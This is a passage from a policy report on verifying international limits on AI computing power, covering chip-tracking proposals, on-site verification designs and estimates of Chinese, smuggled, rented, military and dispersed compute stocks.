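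The US government is moving toward tracking chips, mainly to stop smuggling to China. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for proving the identity and location of GPUs. It has not said when the requirement will take effect. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security uses the records in audits and that the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Even if all of them were B300s, 100,000 GPUs would be about half a percent of a world stock of 50 million H100 equivalents.

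Congress may soon make some form of tracking compulsory. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or some check on inventories for exported advanced AI chips, on terms set by the Commerce Department. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott agreed to attach the act to the annual defense bill. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), his was the last approval needed, but Congress had not yet passed the bill. The version of the act that a House committee approved in March gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose among methods that include audits and timed signals, according to the text Rehman quotes.

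The industry has disagreed about whether such tracking is possible. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives never put this in writing, though Nvidia's expansion of Fleet Intelligence makes Foster's account easier to believe.

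Beijing would learn almost nothing from these measures. The records go to the US government, and the bill covers only chips outside the United States. Beijing also does not regard the measures as a step toward mutual verification. Chow (2026) reported in July, in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, that Beijing had condemned the plan to add this bill and two other chip measures to the defense legislation.

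Both sides could use the same technique if each ran its own timing servers and the system covered chips at home as well as abroad. Both would also have to observe the factory as it records each chip's key. Even then, Chinese officials would be relying on an American company's chips and software for accurate reports, and might suspect a hidden off switch. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written by supporters of the bill, says the bill rules out such switches. But the clause it quotes states only that the law does not require them, so a foreign government would want to examine the chip itself.

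### Checking what the chips do

A government that knows where the chips are may still not know how their owners use them. Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification that could show this. The layers depend on different things, so a violator who defeated one would still face the others. A full version of any layer could in principle verify compliance on its own.

| Layer | What verifiers would get | Main weakness |
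|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | A log of what the chip ran | The verifier may not trust the chip's maker, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | A record of data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Analog sensors | Measurements such as power use | Verifiers need trusted computers to compare the readings with declared work |
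| Whistleblower programs | Reports from insiders | Few people may know of a violation, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Evidence from spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other states may not believe it |

The on-chip layer would build on existing features. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software, and confidential computing can produce signed evidence of which program is running. Baker and colleagues judge that this layer could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. It also makes verifiers most dependent on the manufacturer, because they would need to compare a scan of the finished chip with its published design to be sure nobody had added a hidden circuit.

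Network taps are separate devices on the cables between chips. Chips that train a large model together constantly exchange data, so the traffic reveals a lot about the work. Both sides could examine a tap before installing it, which would be easier than examining an AI chip because a tap is much simpler.

Power sensors support what researchers call compute accounting. The operator declares every job the cluster ran. Verifiers re-run a random sample on computers that both sides trust, to check that the jobs produce the declared results, and use the power readings to estimate the cluster's total work. If the declared jobs account for all of that work, the cluster did not also carry out a secret training run.

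An operator could try to make room for undeclared work by exaggerating how inefficient its declared jobs were. If it said that a job used 30 percent of the chips' peak speed when 40 percent was achievable, it would free a quarter of the chip time, equivalent to 25,000 chips in a cluster of 100,000. Baker and colleagues therefore list better models of achievable efficiency, and tests for code written to make the re-run misleading, among the things researchers still need to develop.

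Scher and Thiergart favor a cruder approach that would make large training runs impractical. Operators would group chips in sets of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each set and very slow ones between sets. The slow connections could carry the text that goes into and out of a finished model, but not the much larger amount of data needed to train across sets. Inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code. The limit would become less effective if developers learned to train well over slow connections.

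Whistleblower programs and interviews would be the quickest layers to put in place, since they need no new technology. The American financial regulator already pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties resulting from their information. Wasil and colleagues cite a case against Merrill Lynch in which three whistleblowers shared $83 million. But those informants reported to their own government and were protected by its laws. An engineer who told a foreign inspector about a secret state project could be prosecuted for espionage, so an agreement would have to require each state to protect such people. A state that was cheating would have a strong incentive to break that promise.

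### A design for rivals who trust nobody's chips

Two rivals may never agree on a chip that both trust. The low-trust working draft tries to do without one, using parts that suppliers already sell and fitting them to existing data centers. It works in four steps:

1. A tap on the data center's network copies the traffic and computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the data. The fingerprint does not reveal what the data were.
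2. The tap signs the hash and sends it to the verifier. The operator keeps the data.
3. Later, the verifier chooses some hashes at random, and the operator has to deliver the matching data to an isolated set of computers on the site.
4. Those computers confirm that the data match the hash, re-run the work and report only what the two sides agreed to disclose, such as whether the work was permitted.

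The operator can't replace a record after learning that the verifier has chosen it, because the new data would not match the old hash. By the same sampling formula, if one job in a thousand broke the rules, about 3,000 random audits would have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one.

Each side would use its own hardware for the steps it most needs to trust, and the two sides would cross-check the results. Simple optical parts, which inspectors can examine directly, would connect the two sides' hardware. The design still needs continuous physical security, because a cable that bypassed the tap would defeat it. Sensors would monitor the perimeter and the taps, and inspectors would return at random times.

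The draft relies on deterrence. A state that cheats in secret has to avoid detection every time, so a moderate chance of discovery may be enough to deter it, provided that this chance multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. This argument is persuasive for small violations, but much less so if a government believes that one successful project would give it a decisive advantage, since hardly any penalty would then outweigh the gain.

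Inspectors would also have to deal with false alarms, because a failed match might result from faulty software or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit rather than from cheating. Excusing every failure would make cheating safe, but the agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every failure as a violation. The draft calls for tests to learn what ordinary errors look like, and for an agreed procedure to determine whether a failure was due to error or malice.

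### How soon the methods could be ready

Counting hardware is possible now, while most methods for checking its use need years of development.

| Method | What it would show | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| On-site counts and cameras | Declared chips are present and stay there | Almost immediately, with access (MIRI) |
| Whistleblower programs and interviews | Leads on any kind of violation | Relatively little preparation (Baker and colleagues) |
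| Timed signals | A chip is no farther away than claimed | A software update, but not yet secure against states (MIRI) |
| Secure processor attached to each chip | The chip's work matches the declaration | Under two years to design and test, then installation (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Monitoring hardware plus a jointly verified data center | Data centers follow rules on AI development and use | A few years of serious effort (Harack and colleagues) |

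The last estimate comes from *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues. It finds that states could not verify rules on data center computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. It considers agreements to pool AI resources in a shared project already verifiable. The report deliberately assumes difficult conditions, in which developers will be able to train models across many small sites, algorithms will improve quickly, and even secret military uses might have to follow the rules. It also proposes a jointly verified data center, where both sides could run checks on confidential data without either seeing it.

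The low-trust draft sets installation within weeks or months as a design requirement, not a forecast. It also aims to keep the cost under 10 percent of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally under 1 percent. For 100,000 chips at $34,000 each, 1 percent would be $34 million.

All these periods start when serious work begins, and so far few people have begun it. Scher and Thiergart made their estimate of under two years in November 2024. In 2026 IFP, an American think tank, still judged that none of the main technologies for monitoring AI computing were mature, and reported that barely 50 people in the world were working on them, even on an optimistic count. It proposes a consortium of government and industry that would build test clusters and pay prizes to teams that cheat on a mock agreement without getting caught. An ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions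 of dollars, compared with $32 billion for Stargate Abilene.

The lack of verification technology also limits what states could agree on. IFP expects that an agreement made today would have to rely on intrusive measures such as large-scale inspections or shutting down data centers. Inspectors can confirm fairly easily that a data center is off, but it is much harder to confirm that it is running a permitted model and not training a forbidden one. States that wanted a narrow limit might therefore be able to verify only a broad halt.

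### Trade secrets, customers' data and military work

Companies would object that inspectors might steal their technology. A trained model is a set of files that cost enormous sums to produce but that a thief could copy in hours, and even a cluster's layout may interest a competitor. This objection is fairly easy to meet for a chip count, because inspectors need to see serial numbers, not code. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets a state cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers during a surprise inspection. An AI agreement could allow the same, and the operator could also escort the inspectors and check their equipment.

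Checks on how the chips are used would carry a greater risk of exposing secrets. The low-trust draft proposes keeping confidential data on the site, even in encrypted form, and releasing only hashes and agreed findings. IFP describes another idea, in which an AI system that both sides trust would examine the sensitive material, answer a narrow question such as whether a breach had occurred, and then have its memory wiped. Both ideas depend on security that nobody has tested against a major intelligence service, so companies have good reason to ask for trials first.

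Customers' data raise a separate problem because the customers are not parties to the agreement. A hospital that uses a cloud company's chips has not agreed to let a foreign government audit its work. Counting chips does not affect the hospital, and random audits would cover only a small share of jobs. But to allow audits, the operator must keep the data, or be able to reproduce them, for as long as the verifier might ask for them. That could conflict with a promise to delete them. Customers who hold their own encryption keys would also have to cooperate. Verifiers could avoid most of these problems by auditing only customers that rent thousands of chips.

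The hardest of these objections to answer is that armed forces use commercial clouds. In 2022 the Pentagon gave Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle a shared cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. Some of the companies whose chips a rival would most want to count therefore also work for the American military. Harack and colleagues describe a tradeoff between transparency and security, in which the openness that proves compliance may also expose a state's weaknesses. Even a list of sites could help an enemy choose targets, although satellites already reveal the largest ones.

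States could move military work to separate buildings, and the Oxford report advises keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. Inspectors might then count the chips in the military buildings but not examine their use. This would protect secrets but leave the use of many chips unverified. If an agreement exempted 5 percent of a stock of 50 million H100e, 2.5 million would be exempt, more than the estimated 1.74 million OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Alternatively, the same privacy-preserving checks could apply to military work, but generals would have to trust the technology even more than companies do.

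### Negotiating access with few owners

Having few owners would make some of the negotiation easier. Washington could work out one inspection procedure with five companies, whose data centers are probably more alike than those of fifty smaller firms would be. Similarly, Scher and Thiergart argue that the more the world's compute is concentrated under a few governments, the fewer governments have to take part.

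But the big cloud companies also have the most to protect. A Microsoft or Amazon site may serve thousands of customers, including banks, foreign governments and defense contractors, while a neocloud that rents a whole site to one developer has only that customer to consult. Each large owner can also do more to obstruct an agreement. If Google refused to cooperate with inspectors and the US government did not force it to, about a quarter of the world's compute, by estimates for the end of 2025, would go uncounted.

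American officials might object that the inspections would be unequal, because American companies own most of the world's AI chips. Under equal rules, Chinese inspectors could check far more computing capacity than American inspectors could. Negotiators could limit each side to the same number of visits, as arms control treaties have often done. But those visits would cover a smaller fraction of the American-owned chips than of the Chinese ones, which would give China more reason to object than the United States.

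Wasil and colleagues expect a state's willingness to accept intrusive inspections to depend on how much it distrusts the other side and how seriously it takes the dangers of AI. Concentrated chip ownership affects neither. If two governments wanted inspections, having fewer owners to deal with would make them easier to organize, but it would not persuade a government that refused to let foreign inspectors into a data center.

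## State-owned, military and Chinese clusters

The fourth premise is that the chips outside the big American companies are too few or too visible to allow a breakout. Many of those chips belong to governments or to companies in China, where the US government cannot demand records. China alone has access to the equivalent of several million H100s.

Some governments own and run AI clusters themselves, as the US Department of Energy does with El Capitan, a supercomputer for nuclear weapons research. Because the government that declares such a cluster also operates it, inspectors could check its account only against the supplier's. Other governments sponsor clusters owned by companies, which keep invoices, leases and electricity bills that inspectors could also check.

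A government may also be able to command the owner of a private cluster that received no public money. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organizations to support state intelligence work. The US Defense Production Act gives the president a milder power to make companies put government orders ahead of others. Private ownership therefore affects who has the records, but it doesn't prevent a government from gaining access to the chips.

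### How much compute China has

IFP estimated in October 2026 that China had access to 4.6 million H100e and would have 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which relays a report in the *South China Morning Post*. The 4.6 million is roughly a tenth of the world stock and includes about 1 million H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad. The remaining 3.6 million or so come from legal imports, smuggling and Chinese factories.

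An older estimate, published in spring 2026 by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, explains its method in more detail. *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up the computing power that Chinese companies obtain through every route and reached a total of 2.8 million H100e, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

| Route | Median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | Who has records |
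|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Nvidia and AMD |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | Smugglers and their customers |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Chinese chip companies |
| Rental abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Foreign cloud companies |

By these medians, companies outside China have records for about half of the total. The United States could check that half without China's help, at least where the records belong to American companies. To check the other half, about 1.4 million H100e, it would need inspections, intelligence or Chinese records.

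Two cross-checks gave similar totals. A second ChinaTalk article estimated how much compute China would need to train and run its models, and also got about 2.8 million H100e. That estimate relied heavily on guesswork, so the close match may be partly luck. A reader of the first article pointed to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, which put the country's AI computing power at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is $10^{15}$ operations a second. If the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, as Chinese statistics on AI computing usually do, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, compared with ChinaTalk's 1.8 million without the rented chips.

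### Whether China has hyperscalers of its own

An agreement between the United States and China would be easier to verify if a few companies owned most of the chips on both sides, but no public source divides China's chips by owner. Epoch AI puts all Huawei Ascend chips in a single category for Chinese companies. The closest available breakdown covers only Nvidia chips ordered in 2024, when the research firm Omdia estimated that ByteDance and Tencent each ordered about 230,000. Many of these were probably H20s, each equivalent to 0.15 H100s.

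Chinese spending on AI infrastructure does look concentrated. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026) projects that it will double this year to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), with ByteDance contributing most to the increase. The survey also covered Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and the state telecom operators China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, along with two AI developers and four independent data center operators, which are much smaller. The eight companies named here may therefore account for most of the spending, and they are about as few as the seven American firms that owned most of the world's compute. But Rhodium Group did not survey every buyer, and capital spending is an imprecise guide to chips.

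Ownership of the buildings is more dispersed. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, has mapped over 1,000 Chinese data center facilities run by more than 60 operators. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that these facilities have more than 24 gigawatts of capacity, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States. ByteDance occupies about a fifth of China's capacity and rents nearly all of it. The state telecom operators own a third. GDS and VNET, the two Chinese data center landlords listed in the United States, won barely a third of recent orders from ByteDance and Alibaba. Many of the other landlords publish little.

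Most of this capacity probably runs ordinary servers. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's Horinger data center in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100e and 170 megawatts of computing equipment, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e. If all 3.6 million H100e that China does not rent abroad needed that much power, they would use 7.6 gigawatts, less than a third of the country's capacity. Nvidia's chips need less. Inspectors with a list of Chinese data centers would therefore still have to find out which ones held AI chips.

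State institutions add many more possible locations for AI chips. *Eastern Data, Western Compute* is a government program to build data centers in China's inland provinces, where land and electricity are cheaper. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) reports that a year after the program began, China had 14 national supercomputing centers and 60 "intelligent computing centers". The number of centers is a poor guide to how many AI chips they hold. Universities also buy chips, and *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026), a study by the nonprofit C4ADS, used Chinese government records to trace restricted Nvidia chips to universities.

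Some chip owners are harder to predict. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes Chinese financing documents indicating that Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor. The distributor reportedly bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are accurate, a count limited to cloud companies would have missed servers that a leading developer was using.

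Beijing could probably count most of China's AI chips quickly by ordering eight or so large companies to report, but Washington would have trouble checking the result. ByteDance, for example, is private and files no public accounts, while Chinese officials can read the quarterly reports of Microsoft or Amazon. Everlyn and colleagues note that published estimates of China's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. Chips may be about as concentrated in China as in the United States, but China has much less of the public disclosure that makes American concentration useful to a rival.

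### Chinese-made chips

Chinese-designed chips passed half of China's AI chip market by July 2026 (Li 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*). An American verifier could not count these chips by asking Nvidia for its shipment figures. Huawei is unlisted and does not publish its AI chip shipments, so outside estimates depend on research into its supply chain. Some smaller designers disclose more because they are selling shares to the public and have to describe their sales in a prospectus.

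Production of Chinese AI chips, at least, is concentrated. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese companies had made chips equivalent to 904,000 H100s. Huawei accounted for about 700,000 of these, and Alibaba's chip division was second with about 70,000. Inspectors who could check Huawei's production would therefore cover nearly four-fifths of the domestic supply.

Export controls have kept that supply small. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less computing power than Nvidia. The main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked next to an AI chip's processor. Another Epoch AI analysis projects that Nvidia's advantage in usable memory will shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, as Chinese memory production grows. Even if Huawei then smuggled in ten times its domestic supply, its output would be only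 about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

These percentages understate how much Huawei's output would matter to an agreement. If Nvidia supplies 60 percent of the 33 million H100e that the world may add in 2026, it will supply about 20 million. A twenty-fifth of that is 800,000 H100e, more than Huawei had made in total by ChinaTalk's count. A government that diverted a year of Huawei's production would have a larger stock than SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025, though Huawei's chips may perform below their specifications.

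Large clusters of Chinese chips can be visible from outside. Epoch AI estimated the capacity of Huawei's Horinger data center partly from satellite images of its cooling equipment, and expects the site to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100 chips in early 2028. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier (2026) finds that Horinger has 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in the world.

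Horinger may soon be small compared with other Chinese data centers. The AI developer Z.ai has finished a 1-gigawatt data center that uses only Chinese chips and has switched part of it on, according to a report covered by James (2026), *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*. If it has as much compute per megawatt as Horinger, it could eventually hold about 480,000 H100e. Z.ai is not one of the big cloud companies, so an agreement that relied on those companies would have to add Z.ai separately.

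Legal imports could also quickly increase China's stock of AI chips. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exports of 3 million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 had arrived by November. Any larger deliveries would need American export licenses, so the US government would at least know how many chips it had allowed.

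### Smuggled chips

Smuggled chips appear in American records at first, but those records stop before the chips reach their users. Nobody can count these chips directly, so estimates start from known smuggling cases or from the market in which smugglers sell.

An early estimate came from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank (CNAS, 2025), which found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Among listings that gave the seller's stock, those for servers averaged around 1,200 chips and those for individual cards around 400. CNAS used such evidence and press reports to estimate the number of sellers and how much each one sold. It put the total for 2024 at 140,000 chips, but the true figure could have been between about 20,000 and 800,000.

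Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) added a second method that starts from the other end of the trade. Every smuggled chip leaves a legitimate supply chain and reaches a buyer in China, so estimates from the two ends should roughly agree.

The diversion estimate is based on allegations in indictments and press investigations. These add up to almost 300,000 H100e by the end of 2025. About nine-tenths of this comes from two cases, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other involving Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with close ties to China. Epoch AI reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then increased it to allow for undiscovered smuggling. Its central assumption was that investigators find a quarter of smuggled chips, so each chip found represents four. This multiplier would be ten at a detection rate of 10 percent and 1.25 at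 80 percent.

This method gave a median of 530,000 H100e. The resale method, which multiplies the number of sellers by their volume as CNAS did, gave 700,000. Combining the two gave a median of 660,000 and a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The similar results are somewhat reassuring, but the methods share some evidence, and both rely on a guess about unobserved sales. Epoch AI based its detection rate partly on rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be easier or harder to detect than chip smuggling.

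*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) repeats a much larger figure from earlier work by SemiAnalysis, which found that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. SemiAnalysis says that Asian countries ship more GPUs than data centers outside China report installing. Inspectors would use the same kind of subtraction to reconcile supply with declarations. The firm reserves much of its data for paying subscribers, so outsiders can't reproduce the total.

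The 1.5-gigawatt figure also has to be converted into chips. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* apparently assumes 1,000 watts per chip, with nothing added for servers and cooling. If all 1.5 million chips were Nvidia B200s, each worth about 2.5 H100e, they would equal 3.75 million H100e, which is more than IFP's estimate for all the chips China does not rent abroad. If the 1.5 gigawatts instead includes servers and cooling, it would power about 750,000 chips, or 1.9 million H100e. Older chips would lower both results. The smaller figure is easier to reconcile with the other evidence, particularly since SemiAnalysis's estimate covers most of 2026 and Epoch AI's stops at the end of 2025.

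Public trade statistics suggest that smuggling continued on a large scale. Nanos and colleagues point out that the value of servers China records as imports from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan records as exports to China. Taiwan lists the country to which it ships a server, while China lists the country that made it, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia counts as trade between the two only in China's figures. Ordinary servers can legally take the same route, but the average value of $350,000 to $450,000 suggests that many of the rerouted servers contained AI chips. Nanos and colleagues attribute at least $11 billion of the trade in 2026 to such shipments.

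In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found a similar gap for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the price in the Supermicro case, where $2.5 billion bought about 141,000 H100e, $3 billion would buy about 170,000 H100e and $11 billion about 620,000. If all the servers contained restricted chips, the additional 620,000 H100e would nearly double Epoch AI's estimate for all earlier smuggling.

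The Megaspeed case shows how hard it can be to settle even a physical count of chips. Grunewald reports that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000. It later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but didn't say how many were there. Nvidia had told officials that it visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling. The count was disputed even though the auditor had sold the chips and neither side was a rival government.

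Comparing server purchases with a country's data center capacity can reveal some suspicious orders. A Bangkok company in the Supermicro case reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of servers, which would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred. This check works best in small countries, because the same servers would hardly stand out in the United States or China.

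### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Rented chips are a large and uncertain part of Chinese compute. To estimate them, ChinaTalk added up known projects, such as ByteDance's cluster with Oracle in Johor, Malaysia, and applied a multiplier for those it had not found. It asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute served Chinese companies, and none would say. A US government agency was still mapping these rentals in August 2026, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

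In October, IFP forecast that rented compute would rise from 1 million H100e to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Everlyn and colleagues expected the data center capacity that big Chinese technology companies lease abroad to double to about 4 gigawatts between 2026 and 2029. That figure excludes hundreds of thousands of GPUs that these companies rent from Western clouds. Both forecasts predate the November rule on remote access, so they may be too high.

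Suppliers had begun to restrict the trade before the rule. Downing (2026) reported on November 9, in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, that Nvidia had told its overseas cloud partners that at least 51 percent of their business would have to be non-Chinese. Nanos and colleagues add that data center operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips and that banks have suspended loans for related projects. Some of these chips may soon have new owners, which would complicate any count now under way.

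Rented chips are probably easier to verify than the rest of China's compute, because the owner is outside China and can see which customer is using them. If China broke an agreement, it would also risk losing its rented compute as soon as the owner or host government found out, whereas it could keep using the chips at Horinger.

An agreement would still have to specify which country's total includes these chips. Oracle, an American company, owns chips in Johor, Malaysia, that China's ByteDance uses. If the United States and China each reported only the chips on their own soil, neither would declare them. If the United States reported them as American, a limit on China's stock would leave out compute that ByteDance uses every day. Each side could report both the chips it owns and those it rents, and inspectors could match the two sides' lists.

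The delay in communicating over long distances does not seem to prevent large training runs on these chips. During training, chips mainly exchange data with others in the same cluster, so a developer in Beijing can direct a run in Malaysia over an ordinary connection. ChinaTalk argues that the delay rules such runs out, but a reader replied that it should not, and that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle.

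### National laboratories and sovereign AI

Publicly owned machines have become a smaller part of the world's AI compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that companies' share of the combined performance of large AI systems rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025, while the share of governments and academia fell below 20 percent. The United States accounted for about 75 percent of the total and China for 15 percent.

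The dataset probably overstates the public sector's share in one respect, because research centers are more likely than companies to announce their machines. But it also misses any secret government systems, which would make that share look smaller than it is. China has largely stopped submitting its fastest supercomputers to TOP500, the main public ranking, so governments that once disclosed their machines may not keep doing so.

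Individual public systems are small by commercial standards. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has about 44,500 AMD chips, each roughly as fast as an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic. Germany's JUPITER, which the European Union co-owns, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, and Britain's Isambard-AI has about 5,400. Together the three have around 74,000 H100e, less than Huawei's Horinger site. They would be easy to declare because their existence, location and approximate size are publicly known.

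Newer government projects involve companies more closely. In October 2025 the US Department of Energy, Nvidia and Oracle announced plans for Solstice, a system of 100,000 Blackwell chips at Argonne National Laboratory. At 2.5 H100e per chip, it would have more than three times the capacity of the three existing machines combined. The European Union plans AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and expects private investors to share the cost.

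Most sovereign AI projects are also company-owned. They accounted for 15 percent of Nvidia's sales, which would be more than a million H100e if Nvidia supplied around 60 percent of the 13 million added worldwide in 2025. A count of American hyperscalers' compute would not include these chips unless a hyperscaler owned them, but most should appear in ordinary business records.

Some companies that buy AI chips have close ties to a state. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, and the UAE's national security adviser chairs the Emirati company G42. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorized each company to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or about 88,000 H100e, subject to security and reporting requirements. Those requirements would help the US government keep track of the chips but would not give the Chinese government access to the chips.

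### Classified and military clusters

Too little public information exists about military AI clusters to estimate their total size. The US government openly discusses El Capitan, which is unusual for a machine that does classified work. At half its peak 8-bit speed, El Capitan could complete a training run of $10^{26}$ operations in about 26 days. Exempting a single weapons laboratory could therefore undermine a strict limit on training.

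Companies also build classified capacity. In November 2025 Amazon announced plans to spend up to $50 billion on nearly 1.3 gigawatts of AI and supercomputing capacity for the US government, some of it in cloud regions for secret and top-secret work. With the usual overheads, 1.3 gigawatts could supply about 650,000 chips of 1,000 watts each, though much of the capacity may go to other kinds of computers or to unclassified work. A verifier could know that Amazon owned the classified chips but have no prospect of entering the building that housed them.

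Even less is known about the Chinese military's computing power. In 2022, CSET researchers searched public purchase records of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and found only 97 individual AI chips, nearly all designed by American companies. Such records can show which products an army prefers, but not how much computing power it has. The PLA can also use civilian clusters, as American forces use commercial clouds.

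States would have several reasons to ask for exemptions. A military cluster's workload could reveal weapon designs or intelligence targets, and inspectors might leave behind a device that gave their government access to the network. Some of the data may come from allies who have not agreed to inspections. A government might also want an exemption so it could break the agreement later, and other states could not reliably tell this motive from the legitimate ones.

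The standard safeguards agreement under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a state to withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a military use that the treaty does not forbid, such as fueling a submarine. The state must tell the International Atomic Energy Agency the total quantity and composition of the exempt material, but need not reveal classified details of its use. Inspections resume when the material returns to civilian use. An AI agreement could similarly require a state to declare how many chips it had exempted without explaining how it used them. The analogy is imperfect because a state can't easily make a bomb from fuel while it is in a submarine reactor, but could start a forbidden training run on an exempt cluster immediately.

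New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, let inspectors into nuclear bases but protected weapon designs. The host could put covers over the warheads on a missile, so inspectors could count them without seeing their exact shape. Inspectors could count chips in a similar way. From the count, they could work out the most computing the site could do, which may be all they need to know about military work to verify the agreement.

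The Chemical Weapons Convention allows members to request a challenge inspection, at short notice, of sites that another state has not opened. After the inspectors arrive in the country, the inspected state can take up to 108 hours to let them inside the perimeter. In that time an operator could stop a training run and erase its data, but would struggle to remove 100,000 installed chips unnoticed. No member has ever requested such an inspection, partly because an unfounded accusation would hurt the accuser politically. An AI agreement could avoid this problem by scheduling a fixed number of visits each year that require no accusation.

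Exemptions need clear boundaries. In the 1990s Iraq restricted inspectors' access to its "presidential sites", some of which were large compounds with many buildings. The UN and Iraq agreed in February 1998 that inspectors could enter eight of them with diplomats present, but cooperation broke down later that year. A chip agreement could reduce such disputes by listing exempt buildings in advance and limiting their power supply, which inspectors could check by reading a meter outside the fence. A limit of 100 megawatts would allow about 50,000 chips of 1,000 watts each. The parties would have to lower the limit as chips improved, because 50,000 B200s have about as much computing power as 125,000 H100s.

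## Small and dispersed clusters

The other half of the fourth premise concerns private owners outside the big companies: neoclouds, businesses that run their own chips, universities and other operators of small sites. There are probably hundreds of these owners, and together they own several million H100e. They would matter more to an agreement if a developer could train one large model on chips at many separate sites.

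### How much compute is left over

Epoch AI estimates that owners other than hyperscalers held 5.8 million H100e at the end of 2025. Some of these owners are easy to name. It puts the holdings of Chinese companies at about 1 million H100e, just over 5 percent of the world total. CoreWeave held 850,000 and xAI held 550,000, which leaves about 3.4 million.

A second calculation gives a similar result. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership data, owners it does not list separately have roughly a quarter of all Nvidia compute. If Nvidia made 60 to 65 percent of the world stock, those owners have 3.0 to 3.3 million H100e of Nvidia compute. Both calculations rest on Epoch AI's data, so their similar results show only that its figures are consistent with each other.

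The estimate depends heavily on the hyperscalers' share. If they owned 66 percent instead of 71, the remainder would be 4.4 million H100e, and if they owned 76 percent, it would be 2.4 million. The remainder also probably includes most of the chips smuggled to China, which Epoch AI thinks mostly passed through server assemblers or small Asian cloud companies. Subtracting Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e would leave about 2.7 million. If the remainder has since kept its 17 percent share of the growing world stock, it is now about 8.5 million.

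### Hundreds of owners

SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (2025), a ranking of companies that rent out GPUs, tracked 209 providers in November 2025, up from 124 in October 2024. Some may resell other companies' capacity. But the list excludes the many owners that don't rent out their chips, such as universities and the businesses that, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, buy their own chips for greater control or data privacy.

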